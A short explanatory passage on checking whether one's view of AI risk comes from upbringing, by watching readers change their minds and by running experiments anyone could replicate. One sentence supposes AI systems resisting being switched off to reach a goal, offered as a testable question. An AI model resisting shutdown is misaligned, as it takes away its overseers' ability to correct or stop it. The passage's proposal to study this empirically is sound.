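A person can check whether her view of AI risk comes from her upbringing by looking for people whose upbringing should have pushed them the other way. If readers from countries where people worry less about AI become alarmed after studying the argument that it is dangerous, or alarmed readers become calm after studying a reply, upbringing is a less likely explanation of their conclusions. She can also look for steps in the argument that an experiment could test, such as whether AI systems resist being switched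 off when this would stop them reaching a goal. Researchers in Boston and Hangzhou could run the same test, and where they grew up wouldn't affect how the system behaved.
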